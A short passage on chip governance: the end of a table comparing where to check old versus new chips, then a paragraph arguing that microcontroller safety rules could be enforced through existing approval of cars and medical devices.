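| Usefulness of old chips | falls quickly | hardly falls |
| Best thing to check | scanners and photoresist | finished equipment |

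A safety rule for microcontrollers would work better if governments applied it to the equipment that contains them. Regulators already approve cars and medical devices before sale, and they could make approved microcontrollers a condition of that approval. Because a handful of companies design most of the world's microcontrollers, this requirement could cover much of the legal market without any fab inspections. It would make accidents and careless misuse less likely, but it would do little to stop anyone who deliberately built equipment without the safeguards.
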